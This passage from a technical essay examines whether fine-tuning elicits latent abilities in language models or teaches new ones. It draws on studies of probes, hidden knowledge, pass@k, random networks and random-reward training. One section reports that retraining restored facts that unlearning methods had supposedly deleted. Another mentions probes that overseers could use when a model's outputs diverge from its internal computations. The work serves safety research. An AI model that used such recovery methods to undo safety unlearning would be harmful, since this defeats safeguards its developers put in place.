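Gekhman and colleagues call a scoring method external if it uses only the model's token probabilities. They tried three: the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model outputs "correct" when asked to judge the answer. An internal method may also use the model's activations. Theirs was a linear probe that estimates from the activations whether an answer is correct. They define hidden knowledge as cases where an internal method ranks answers better than every external one.

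One example is asking Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Chance of generating it | Adjusted for length | Chance of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
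| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma will most likely answer "BMW" if simply asked the question. If it is asked to check each answer, Volvo Buses and BMW Group will be nearly tied for first. The probe will rank both correct answers highest.

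The full study covered three models of similar size, Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, and about 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, the experimenters sampled 1,000 answers, had another model grade them, and added the correct answer from their dataset if it was not among them. The probe gave a higher K than the best external method for every model and every type of question, by 40 percent on average. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama.

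In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one although the model had not generated it once in 1,000 attempts. (The figure was 7.2 percent when Gekhman and colleagues counted only cases where no correct answer in any form came up and the model gave the dataset's answer a probability below 1 percent.) Luck is unlikely to explain this, because a random ranking would put the correct answer above a hundred different incorrect ones only about 1 percent of the time. The probe also probably did not pick out the added answer just because it was the only candidate that had not come from the model. In training, the probe's examples of correct answers were the model's own first choices, and its examples of incorrect answers came from a sampling setting that favours improbable text. A probe that had learned to detect oddity instead of error would therefore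 have given the added answer a lower score.

Still, the probe can identify these answers only when they are supplied to it. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 sampled raised average accuracy from 21.2 percent, the score for the model's first choice, to 23.7 percent. When the experimenters also added correct answers missing from the samples, accuracy rose to 32 percent, but this method requires already knowing the correct answers.

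Whether knowledge counts as "hidden" also depends on which external methods the experimenters tried. Their definition requires an internal method to beat every external one, but they tested only three, with a single wording of each question. Another prompt might have elicited some of the answers.

### Facts that a model can recite but not report

An older experiment shows how much a model's answers can depend on the text around a question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models only on these biographies, until the models predicted the first token of each detail with more than 99 percent accuracy. Then they fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and asked the same questions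 about the other half, whose biographies the models had memorised just as well.

The models answered 9.7 percent of the questions correctly, and more than half of that came from dates of birth. Larger models, more passes through the biographies and many fine-tuning settings did not help. But when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6 percent.

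Allen-Zhu and Li used linear probes to find out why. In the models that had seen one biography per person, a probe could predict the employer with nearly 100 percent accuracy from the token immediately before the employer's name, but with only about 2 percent accuracy from almost any earlier point in the text. The models had tied the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person. Results were better for dates of birth because they always came straight after the name. In the models that had seen five varied biographies per person, the probes could predict all six details almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them.

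One of the invented people, Anya Briar Forger, works at Meta Platforms. A model that has memorised her only biography will supply her employer if the prompt contains the biography up to that point. It will probably fail if asked where she works, even after it has learned to answer such questions about 50,000 other people. But an experimenter could probably find her employer by giving the model her name and letting it recite the whole biography. This readout would take hardly any effort, whereas training the model to answer direct questions did not help here.

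The set-up in *Physics of Language Models* became a standard one for such studies. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the biographies so that no fact follows from any other, so a correct answer has to come from memory rather than reasoning. But memorising a single text does not always leave facts inaccessible to questions, as it did for Allen-Zhu and Li. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), Wu, Das and colleagues made a small model with ordinary pretraining memorise 100 invented pairs of books and authors, joined by a meaningless token. After they fine-tuned it on one of the pairs, using one ordinary question, the model answered that question correctly for the other books and answered new wordings of it correctly about three quarters of the time.

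The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. In both experiments, fine-tuning could make the model retrieve a fact stored next to the name in the question. Wu and colleagues' format put each author directly after the book and the meaningless token, just as the biographies put each date of birth directly after the person's name. Their model could also already interpret questions about authors.

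### Encoded in some contexts, known in all

Much larger models show a similar dependence on context. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, without looking at activations. They say that a model encodes a fact if it usually gets the fact right in at least one of two tasks that begin with the original Wikipedia text, cut off just before the answer. They say that it knows the fact if it usually answers all four ordinary questions about it correctly. Two of the questions follow the direction of the article (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reverse it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

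The strongest models encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not state between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer directly. Calderon and colleagues conclude that most errors by such models come from failed recall rather than missing knowledge.

Their definitions alone would produce part of this gap. Suppose a model had a 90 percent chance of passing each of the six tests for a fact, independently of the others, and the Wikipedia text did not help. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks 99 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, but all four questions only 66 percent of the time, since 0.9⁴ is about 0.66. Those figures are close to the real ones. Tests of the same fact are not independent, so the real effect must be smaller, but the headline figures do not show by how much.

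The reverse questions are better evidence. Nearly all the models did worse on these than on direct questions when they had to produce the answer. When they only had to pick it from a list, reverse questions were no harder, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. A model that had stored no connection from the club to the band should have had trouble with both formats. Mutual information cannot describe this case because it is always the same in both directions, while usable information can differ between them. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard, so a reader with limited computing power can get far more information about the product from the primes than about the primes from the product.

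Calderon and colleagues suggest that what other researchers call hidden knowledge may also be knowledge that the right context would bring out. If so, a probe and a Wikipedia page in the prompt can reach the same knowledge, and whether it counts as hidden depends on whether the experimenter thought to supply the page.

### How many tries count as being able

A readout also needs a budget, because asking only whether a model could possibly produce the answer is too weak a test. A language model's last step, a function called softmax, turns each token's score s into a probability proportional to e^s, which is never zero. Unless the sampling program discards unlikely tokens, every model can therefore produce every text that fits within its length limit, including a proof that nobody has found and all the numbers in the invented telephone directory.

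The formula for pass@k shows what the choice of budget does. Suppose that a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 10,000. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts is

1 − 0.9999^64 ≈ 0.6 percent.

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 63 percent in 10,000 attempts and 99.995 percent in 100,000. An evaluator who samples 64 answers will almost certainly report that the model cannot solve the problem, one who samples 100,000 will almost certainly report that it can, and neither is mistaken. But the second result matters only to someone who can pick out the rare correct answers. A program can do this for a proof or for code with good tests, but usually not for a question like who employs an obscure person.

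Failed attempts are also weaker evidence than they seem. If none of n samples is correct, one can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.3 percent for 1,000 samples and 2.3 percent for 128.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune three models to answer factual questions without writing out any reasoning, then tested them on facts that the training had not covered. Llama 3.1's accuracy on the Natural Questions dataset rose from 30 to 46 percent. Before the training, they had sampled 128 answers to each test question. When 9 to 16 of the samples were correct but the model's first choice was wrong, the training corrected the first choice about half the time. When none of the samples was correct, the training still corrected the first choice in 6 to 13 percent of cases.

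Yang and colleagues infer that these last facts were in the models but deeply suppressed. Some of the answers may instead be better guesses, since training could make a model better at picking likely answers without changing its memory of the fact. In most other cases, Yang and colleagues' sampling results support their interpretation. After training, the models did as well with one or two samples as they had with 16 or 32 before, and at 256 samples the difference had nearly disappeared. We would expect this if training had mostly raised the probability of answers the models had previously ranked low.

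In the same experiment, the conclusion about what the model knows again depends on the readout. Fine-tuning Llama with examples on the same questions left its accuracy on new facts at about 29 percent. A researcher who had used only this method would have concluded that the model had no better recall to elicit.

What a model can recall also depends on how much computation it does before answering. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used models that can either answer at once or write out reasoning first, so the parameters stayed the same. Reasoning improved the recall of simple facts at every number of samples they tried, up to 100. Meaningless filler also helped. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, it got 26.2 percent of one set of questions right, compared with 20.6 percent when it answered at once,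 though real reasoning helped more. A single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, so the extra computation must have caused some of the improvement. However, performance on these questions fell once the filler went beyond about 2,000 tokens.

### Making a rare answer common

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, make the distinction depend on the budget available. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice under finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Further training is elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more probable, and creation if it adds new behaviours to the set.

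They begin from a common form of fine-tuning by reward, which tries to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the base model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and β sets the price of moving away. If the base model gives an answer y the probability p₀(y), and the answer earns a reward R(y), then the best possible result is

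q(y) = p₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal outcome is therefore the base model's own distribution, reweighted in favour of rewarded answers. For two answers a and b,

ln[q(a)/q(b)] = ln[p₀(a)/p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β.

The last term is the tilt that the reward supplies. Suppose the correct solution to the earlier problem, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000, earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0. To make the solution as likely as all other answers together, the tilt must offset its odds of 1 to 9,999. That takes a tilt of ln 9,999, or about 9.2, which requires a β of about 0.11. The solution's probability rises only to 0.03 percent at a β of 1, but it reaches 1.5 percent at 0.2 and 69 percent at 0.1. A benchmark score could therefore rise sharply when a developer changes β, even though the change only reweights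 the model's existing answers.

Li and Liu apply the same formula to fine-tuning on examples. They treat an answer as rewarding to the extent that it is more common in the examples than in the base model's output. Therefore, neither training on examples nor training with rewards is inherently elicitation or creation. Examples from a stronger model or a long search may take a model further than rewards for what it already produces.

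However, the formula does not locate the boundary between eliciting and teaching. An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ needs a tilt of about 115 instead of 9.2, which is larger but still finite. The formula also describes the best possible result, not what training will achieve. Training can reward a solution only after sampling it, and the formula does not include the sampling budget. A program that samples 64 attempts per round will need about 156 rounds, on average, to see the 1-in-10,000 solution once. For the answer at 10⁻⁵⁰, it would need about 10⁴⁸ rounds, so in practice training would never reach it.

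Li and Liu divide the possibilities into four regimes. In demonstration-covered elicitation, the base model already behaves in the desired way fairly reliably, and training makes it more consistent. Following a format is a typical example. In tail reweighting, the behaviour is rare, but enough sampling produces complete examples of it, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment. In barrier-crossing discovery, success depends on a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, so ordinary sampling rarely succeeds, and training also needs search, tools or feedback on the steps. In the unsupported regime, the base model gives the behaviour zero probability, and only new information or a different model can supply it.

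Taken literally, the unsupported regime is empty, because softmax never gives a probability of zero. Li and Liu present it as a limiting case, and in practice it can only mean a probability too low for the budget. The line between a rare behaviour and one behind a barrier also depends on how the model is sampled. If a task has 20 steps and the model has a 50 percent chance of getting each one right, about one in a million attempts produces a complete solution. If a program can check every step and repeat the ones that fail, the same base model reaches the same solution in about 40 attempts at single steps.

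Li and Liu accept this, writing that the regimes depend on the base model, sampling method, evaluation method and computing budget. A single training run can therefore be both elicitation and creation. If it raises the probability of the 1-in-10,000 solution to 69 percent, it has created an ability for users who would try 64 times and elicited an existing one for users who would try 100,000 times.

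### Why some readouts are still better than others

Once an experimenter has stated her readout, the result is not up to her. Allen-Zhu and Li chose to test their models with questions, but the score of 9.7 percent depended on how the models answered. This is a reply to a possible objection, that the view makes knowledge a matter of taste because an experimenter can get whichever verdict she likes by choosing the readout.

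Success on a problem is a stronger verdict than failure, because a model that solves it within 64 samples also solves it within 100,000, whereas a model that fails within 64 may succeed with more. This orders sampling budgets but not different readouts, which can disagree about which model knows more. In *Inside-Out*, at least one of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct for 49.8 percent of Gemma's questions and 44.2 percent of Llama's. With the missing correct answers added, however, the probe ranked a correct answer first for only 27.6 percent of Gemma's questions and 34.5 percent of Llama's. The sets of questions differed slightly between models, but not by nearly enough to explain this reversal. A single scale from latent to absent, of the kind that program length was supposed to provide, cannot represent both results.

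A readout can still be better or worse for a purpose. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, compared how well two readouts predict what a model can learn next. They took relations that a model already knew, such as the continent of each city or country, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned the model on some of the places, without stating the rule, and tested it on the rest. A model that has learned to answer "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich if it can use what it knows about continents.

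Mehri and Schütze repeated this with 70 relations and eleven models. Before fine-tuning, they measured how often each model recalled the original answers and how accurately a linear probe could read them from its activations. The probe's accuracy predicted success on the new task, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 within each model. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for recall, the number of places and answers, and how often the places appear in pretraining text. They call a fact "active" if it supports new learning and "inert" if a model can recall it but not build on it.

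This doesn't make linear probes the best readout in general. Mehri and Schütze trained the probe to sort the same places into the same groups as the fine-tuning did, with different labels, so the probe's task closely resembled the one it was used to predict. A readout seems to be informative about a use to the extent that it resembles that use. For someone who will ask a chatbot one question, the relevant readout is one answer. For someone who wants to find a flaw in a program and can test each attempt automatically, it is pass@k with k in the thousands or more. A company about to publish a model's parameters has to consider fine-tuning by the most effective method a stranger could afford. For an overseer who suspects that a model's answers do not match what it has computed internally, a probe may be valuable even if the model would never output the correct answer.

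Whatever the purpose, the experimenter should check how well the same readout does without access to the model's knowledge. Random guessing among four options gives a pass@16 of 99 percent, so a high pass@16 on a multiple-choice test is not evidence of knowledge. With ten billion guesses and someone to confirm the right one, any model could produce any ten-digit phone number without knowing it. The definition of usable information includes this kind of comparison, because it subtracts the loss with X from the loss without it. The check is easy for sampling but harder for a probe or a fine-tuning run, since either may learn the task from its own training examples.

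## Whether the method of reading supplies the ability it reports

A readout that is too powerful may indicate an ability the model lacks, and one that is too simple will miss an ability the model has. People who hold that eliciting and teaching are different kinds of change need a readout that avoids both errors, because otherwise no experiment can show which abilities the model had before the change. People who hold that knowledge is relative to a readout do not expect to find one that avoids both.

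### Two bits and their exclusive-or

Suppose two of a model's activations, a and b, each hold one bit. For instance, a is 1 if a sentence is a question, and b is 1 if it is in the past tense. The four combinations of a and b are equally common. An experimenter wants to know whether the model knows their exclusive-or, which is 1 only if exactly one of the bits is 1.

A linear probe fails here for the same reason that a weighted sum could not tell whether two coins matched. Training drives both of its weights to zero, and it is right 50 percent of the time. (Someone who set the weights by hand could get three of the four cases right, but no weighted sum gets all four.) A two-layer probe can compute two intermediate numbers first:

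h₁ = max(0, a + b), h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), answer = h₁ − 2h₂.

If both bits are 0, the answer is 0. If exactly one is 1, then h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the answer is 1. If both are 1, then h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and the answer is 0. The two-layer probe therefore scores 100 percent.

The model supplied both bits, and without them the probe could have done no better than chance. But nothing in the model had combined the bits. The probe combined them, and it learned how from its training labels. There are 16 ways to assign a yes or a no to the four cases, and a two-layer probe could have learned any of them. If the probe's perfect score showed that the model knows the exclusive-or, the same argument would show that the model knows every other function of the two bits, including those it has never computed.

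Even a linear probe supplies part of what it reports, though less than a two-layer probe does. It would find the exclusive-or only if a third activation already held it, just as the weighted sum needed the product of the two coins. But it can learn 14 of the 16 functions by itself, all except the exclusive-or and its opposite. For example, it can learn whether both bits are 1, so a model that stores the bits separately and never compares them would pass a linear test for that.

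### Giving the probe a task that the model cannot know

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes took ELMo's activations for one word in a sentence and predicted which of 45 parts of speech the word was, such as adjective or singular noun.

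For comparison, they built a control task. A program drew a part of speech at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave the word that label wherever it occurred. Nothing in English connects "dog" with its random label, so ELMo cannot have learned the pairing, and a probe that gets it right must have memorised it. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

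| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Two-layer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large two-layer probe does nearly as well on labels that ELMo could not have learned, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 lowers its accuracy on the real task by a tenth of a point and makes it far more selective.

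Hewitt and Liang also probed a network with random parameters that received ELMo's word vectors as input. The linear probe reached 96.3 percent accuracy on this network and 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer, so by accuracy alone, ELMo's training seems to add almost nothing. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the random network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. They argue that a probe on the random network can easily identify each word and assign its usual part of speech, whereas words are harder to identify from ELMo's second layer, so the probe has to rely more on what ELMo encodes about the sentence.

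They may also have found a real case of a probe combining features by itself. Their large two-layer probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, although the correct label is singular. They suspect that it detected signs of a plural and of a name separately, then combined them. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

### The reply from information theory

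Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe shows that a model encodes something or has "just learned the task." Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call this a false dichotomy. In their view, a probe estimates the mutual information between the activations and the target. An imperfect probe can only underestimate it, so the most accurate probe, however complex, gives the best estimate. The activations a and b together hold one bit about their exclusive-or, and the two-layer probe recovers that bit, which the linear probe misses. For Pimentel and colleagues, whether the two-layer probe learned the task is not a further question.

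They also criticise control tasks for penalising probes that memorise. The best strategy on a control task is to look up each known word's label and guess the most common label for new words. Memorising is a large part of knowing a language, so they see no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it.

As with the titles of novels, however, if different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentences do, whatever the model has learned. Pimentel and colleagues accept that this follows from their theory, and conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language but nothing about the model.

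*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a language model of standard design with random initial parameters, two different prompts lead to different final activations with probability 1. Gradient updates preserve this. The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them, but Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same activations in billions of comparisons on six real models. They also recovered prompts from the activations at every position. Their program tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the activations at the first position, keeps that token, and then does the same for each later position.

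The proof covers untrained models too, so training can change only how easily a probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues concede that many users of simple probes probably had this ease of access in mind. Their measurements show how much it matters. They compared BERT, a language model from Google, with fastText, which gives a word the same numbers in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits, which their best probe reduced to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Basque, it left 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. A perfect probe would do at least as well with BERT, because BERT's activations identify the word as well as its context. The probe evidently had too few Basque words to learn from, about 73,000.

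Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous definition of ease of access but did not offer one. Usable information is one candidate. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes another, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the activations. Like excess description length, this number rises when a probe learns slowly. Usable information and the 2020 measure both make access a matter of degree, and both depend on which probes the experimenter allows.

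### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommends control tasks. It takes low selectivity to mean only that one cannot tell whether the probe has exploited something irrelevant. But the main assumption behind control tasks, that success on them measures the probe alone, has weakened. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a trained prompt used in place of a classifier scored 74.48 percent on a control task, although other tests had suggested that this kind of probe learns little by itself. A pretrained model can apparently help a probe learn arbitrary labels.

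Experimenters also have to design controls that test for the specific shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when transplanted. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by learning only each activation's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls.

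Many researchers had meanwhile turned from reading activations to changing them. For example, a model should complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with "Juana", and it might do so by tracking the order of the names. To test this, an experimenter looks for the part of the activations that represents the order, copies it from one sentence into another, and checks whether the model's answer changes as predicted. This seems to show what the model uses, and not just what a probe can extract.

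But the experimenter has to train a map to find the right part of the activations, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the map itself can supply the ability. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if a network solves a task, a sufficiently complex map can match the network to any algorithm for that task. In their experiments on sentences like the one about the mango, complex maps reached 100 percent accuracy even on language models with random parameters, which cannot do the task at all. Linear maps came close to that accuracy only on the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues remark that the older debate about probes "was never solved", and they find no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

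Using a language model as the reader has the same risk. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined methods in which one model describes another's activations in words. On some tasks, the descriptions added nothing to what the describing model could get from the original text.

*Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes reversing the probe, so that it predicts the activations from the property. This works well for the exclusive-or. Knowing whether exactly one of the bits is 1 doesn't help to predict either a or b, since each is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the reversed probe detects the exclusive-or only if a third activation holds it. The method works less well for the property that both bits are 1. When that property is true, a and b are both known, and over all four cases it accounts for a third of the variance in each. The reversed probe therefore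 detects it even though the model has never compared the bits.

### What training can find in a random network

Fine-tuning has a similar problem. When a very small change to a model's parameters produces an ability, the natural inference is that the model already had it. Networks with random parameters are a good test of this inference because they have learned nothing.

Some experimenters have left every parameter of a network at its random initial value and trained only a mask, which deletes some of the connections. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that a large random network with such a mask matched a trained ResNet-34 at classifying photographs. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the method also works for translation. With pretrained word vectors, the masked network reached 98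 percent of a small trained model's score.

In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained only the normalisation parameters, which stretch and shift each feature that a network computes, and kept all the others at their random initial values. In a network with 110 layers, the normalisation parameters make up 8,300 of the 1.7 million parameters, or 0.48 percent. After this training, the network classified 69.5 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10 percent by guessing among the ten classes and 93.3 percent after full training. Trained the same way, a network with 866 layers reached 82 percent.

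One can even keep all the parameters fixed and train only a change to the input. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) proves that some small networks with random weights can reach any desired accuracy this way on certain artificial tasks.

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) took transformers, the design that language models use, and trained only the layers that turn tokens into numbers at the start and back into tokens at the end. They left everything in between random. The networks scored 100 percent on four tasks, including adding ten-digit numbers and checking whether parentheses balance. They conclude that some algorithmic capabilities are present in these networks before any training.

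That conclusion makes "present" too easy to satisfy. The same random network would have to contain addition, parenthesis checking and everything else that a suitable encoding could get out of it, just as the two activations would have to contain all 16 functions. The encoding is also fitted to the task. In one of the four tasks, the networks added numbers from 0 to 198, wrapping round to 0 after 198. Training arranged the codes for these numbers in circles, which suit this kind of addition and which fully trained networks also learn. At width 1,024, the trained layers for this task have roughly 400,000 parameters, enough to hold much of what the network needed to learn.

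The percentage of parameters that change is a poor guide to how much training has added. If each of Frankle and colleagues' 8,300 parameters takes up 32 bits, together they can hold about 266,000 bits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and each label carries about 3.3 bits because the ten classes are equally common, so the labels total about 166,000 bits. Those parameters are only 0.48 percent of the network, but in principle they could store the correct label for every training image. A mask takes one bit per connection, or tens of millions of bits in a large network.

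The change to 13 parameters that improved Qwen's arithmetic is tiny when measured in bits, so it is much better evidence of a latent ability. A comparison with a random network of the same design, like the one with Olmo3-7B, is also much better evidence. *Break It Down* (2023) trained masks to find the parts of a network responsible for particular subtasks, then repeated the training on random networks as a control. If the masks had been equally successful there, what the trained network had learned would not have explained the result.

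### Facts that do not follow from one another

Researchers can test for one kind of knowledge without the test itself supplying the answer. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested methods meant to delete dangerous knowledge from a model. A model treated this way stops giving the answers but may still have them. Retraining it on the same facts would not show whether it had kept them, because it could learn them again.

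They therefore chose facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They applied the deletion method to all of them, retrained the model on four fifths, and tested it on the rest. Retraining can undo a general tendency not to answer such questions, but it cannot supply the years of the events left out of the retraining. If the model now gives those years correctly, it must still have had them after the deletion.

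For knowledge that the models had acquired in pretraining, retraining restored accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining to at least 88 percent of the original model's. This was true of all three deletion methods, as long as they left the model's other knowledge largely intact. The percentage slightly overstates the recovery because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scored 60 percent on questions with four options, 88 percent of that would be 52.8 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the model would still have recovered most of its accuracy above chance (27.8 of 35 points, or 79 percent).

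As a check, Deeb and Roger made up birthdays for invented people and trained a model on some of them. The model had not seen any of the birthdays before, and its best score on the rest was 31.2 percent, not much better than guessing. The same reasoning supports the main result of the hidden-knowledge study, since a probe cannot learn who wrote one novel by being trained on who wrote another.

A failure to recover the facts is harder to interpret. When Deeb and Roger first taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to delete them, retraining recovered little after two of the three deletion methods. The birthdays may have been gone, but Deeb and Roger point out that hiding each fact in a different part of the model might also prevent retraining from recovering them. They tried one difficult case, training a model to stop giving some birthdays while still giving others, and retraining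 raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35 to 83 percent.

For independent facts, an experiment can show that the knowledge was already there, and this finding doesn't depend on how few examples the experimenter used. This supports the view that eliciting and teaching are different kinds of change, at least for facts.

### Why skills resist the test

Suppose an experimenter trains a model on 500 multiplication problems and finds that it then solves 500 others. The model may have been able to multiply beforehand, or it may have learned from the first 500. Testing it on held-out problems doesn't show which, because each training example is evidence for the rule that also solves the held-out ones. The same ambiguity arises if someone can double a square of any size after answering Socrates' questions. If the examples were independent, there would be no common rule to know, and the task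 would be a list of facts. Deeb and Roger accept that their test does not cover abilities such as coding.

Many tasks mix facts that must be learned one by one with rules that can be learned from examples. Knowing that "chien" means "dog" in French gives no hint that "fenêtre" means "window", so an experimenter could train a model on some words and test whether it already knew others. But French word order follows rules, which a few hundred sentences might teach. The test could therefore show that the model already knew the vocabulary without showing whether it already knew the grammar.

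A different approach keeps the correct answers out of the training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models using rewards assigned at random, regardless of the models' answers. They prove that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. They applied the method to successive versions of OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters, and tested them on school arithmetic problems.

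Early in pretraining, neither random nor correct rewards helped. Shortly after the developers switched to a more selective mixture of training text, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5 percent by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs accounted for most of that gain, ending between 59 and 77.5 percent. The average effect also varied between neighbouring versions of the model, ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8 across twelve versions from this later stage.

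In the most telling experiment, Mao and colleagues also removed the arithmetic, replacing each question with random tokens but keeping the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 training runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, no run got above 23 percent. Picking the best run required checking the answers, but a choice among 32 runs conveys at most 5 bits of information. Neither the rewards nor the questions contained any arithmetic to learn, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed to reach 68.5 percent. Mao and colleagues think the training may only have taught it a more reliable way of producing its answers, which most people would still call elicitation.

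So we can show that a model already had a skill, too, if training that contains nothing about the skill brings it out. We learn much less when such training fails to bring a skill out. At the end of the main stage of pretraining, OLMo-2 solved 2.5 percent of the problems. Random rewards added 4.3 points on average, and correct rewards added 79.5. The correct rewards may have taught the model to solve such problems, or they may have selected a way of solving them that it already had but hardly ever used. Random rewards could not have reliably selected that way of solving them even if the model had it, so their small effect doesn't show which explanation is right.

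## Whether combining known skills makes a new skill

The school arithmetic problems that OLMo-2 came to solve through correct rewards require several simpler skills, such as picking out the quantities, adding and multiplying. The model may have had all of these skills before this training. A primitive is a simple skill that forms part of a larger one, and composition means carrying out several primitives in sequence, each on the result of the last. If OLMo-2 had the primitives but could not compose them, some researchers would say the rewards taught it a new skill, and others would say the rewards brought out what was already there.

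### One gate and every Boolean function

A NAND gate takes two bits and returns 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Engineers can build every Boolean function, meaning every function from bits to bits, out of NAND gates alone. The exclusive-or of a and b needs four. If c = NAND(a, b), then

a XOR b = NAND(NAND(a, c), NAND(b, c)).

A standard circuit for adding two ten-digit numbers uses nine gates for each of 34 binary digits, or 306 in all. Bigger circuits can multiply, translate or play chess.

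Having the parts of a skill isn't enough to have the skill. If it were, a model that had learned NAND, which has only four cases, could already add, translate and play chess, because combining NANDs can produce any Boolean function. It could even give the numbers in the invented telephone directory, since a table that turns names into numbers is also a Boolean function. Nobody could ever teach such a model anything, which is absurd.

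Counting every new combination of known skills as a new skill doesn't work either, because anyone who can add would then gain a skill whenever she added two numbers she hadn't added before. A useful rule has to specify what a model still lacks when it has the component skills but fails at a task that combines them.

A model that knows how NAND works still lacks the wiring for a telephone directory. A circuit that returns the right numbers has to contain them, so giving the model that circuit also gives it the directory. Most Boolean functions also have no short description. There are 2^1024 functions from ten bits to one, so a typical one takes about 1,024 bits to describe, and knowing how NAND works hardly shortens the description. Addition has a short description because its circuit repeats the same nine gates. But even a model that knows this circuit may make a mistake in carrying it out.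 If it gets each gate right 99 percent of the time, it will get all 306 right in only about 5 percent of attempts.

### Choosing a chain and carrying it out

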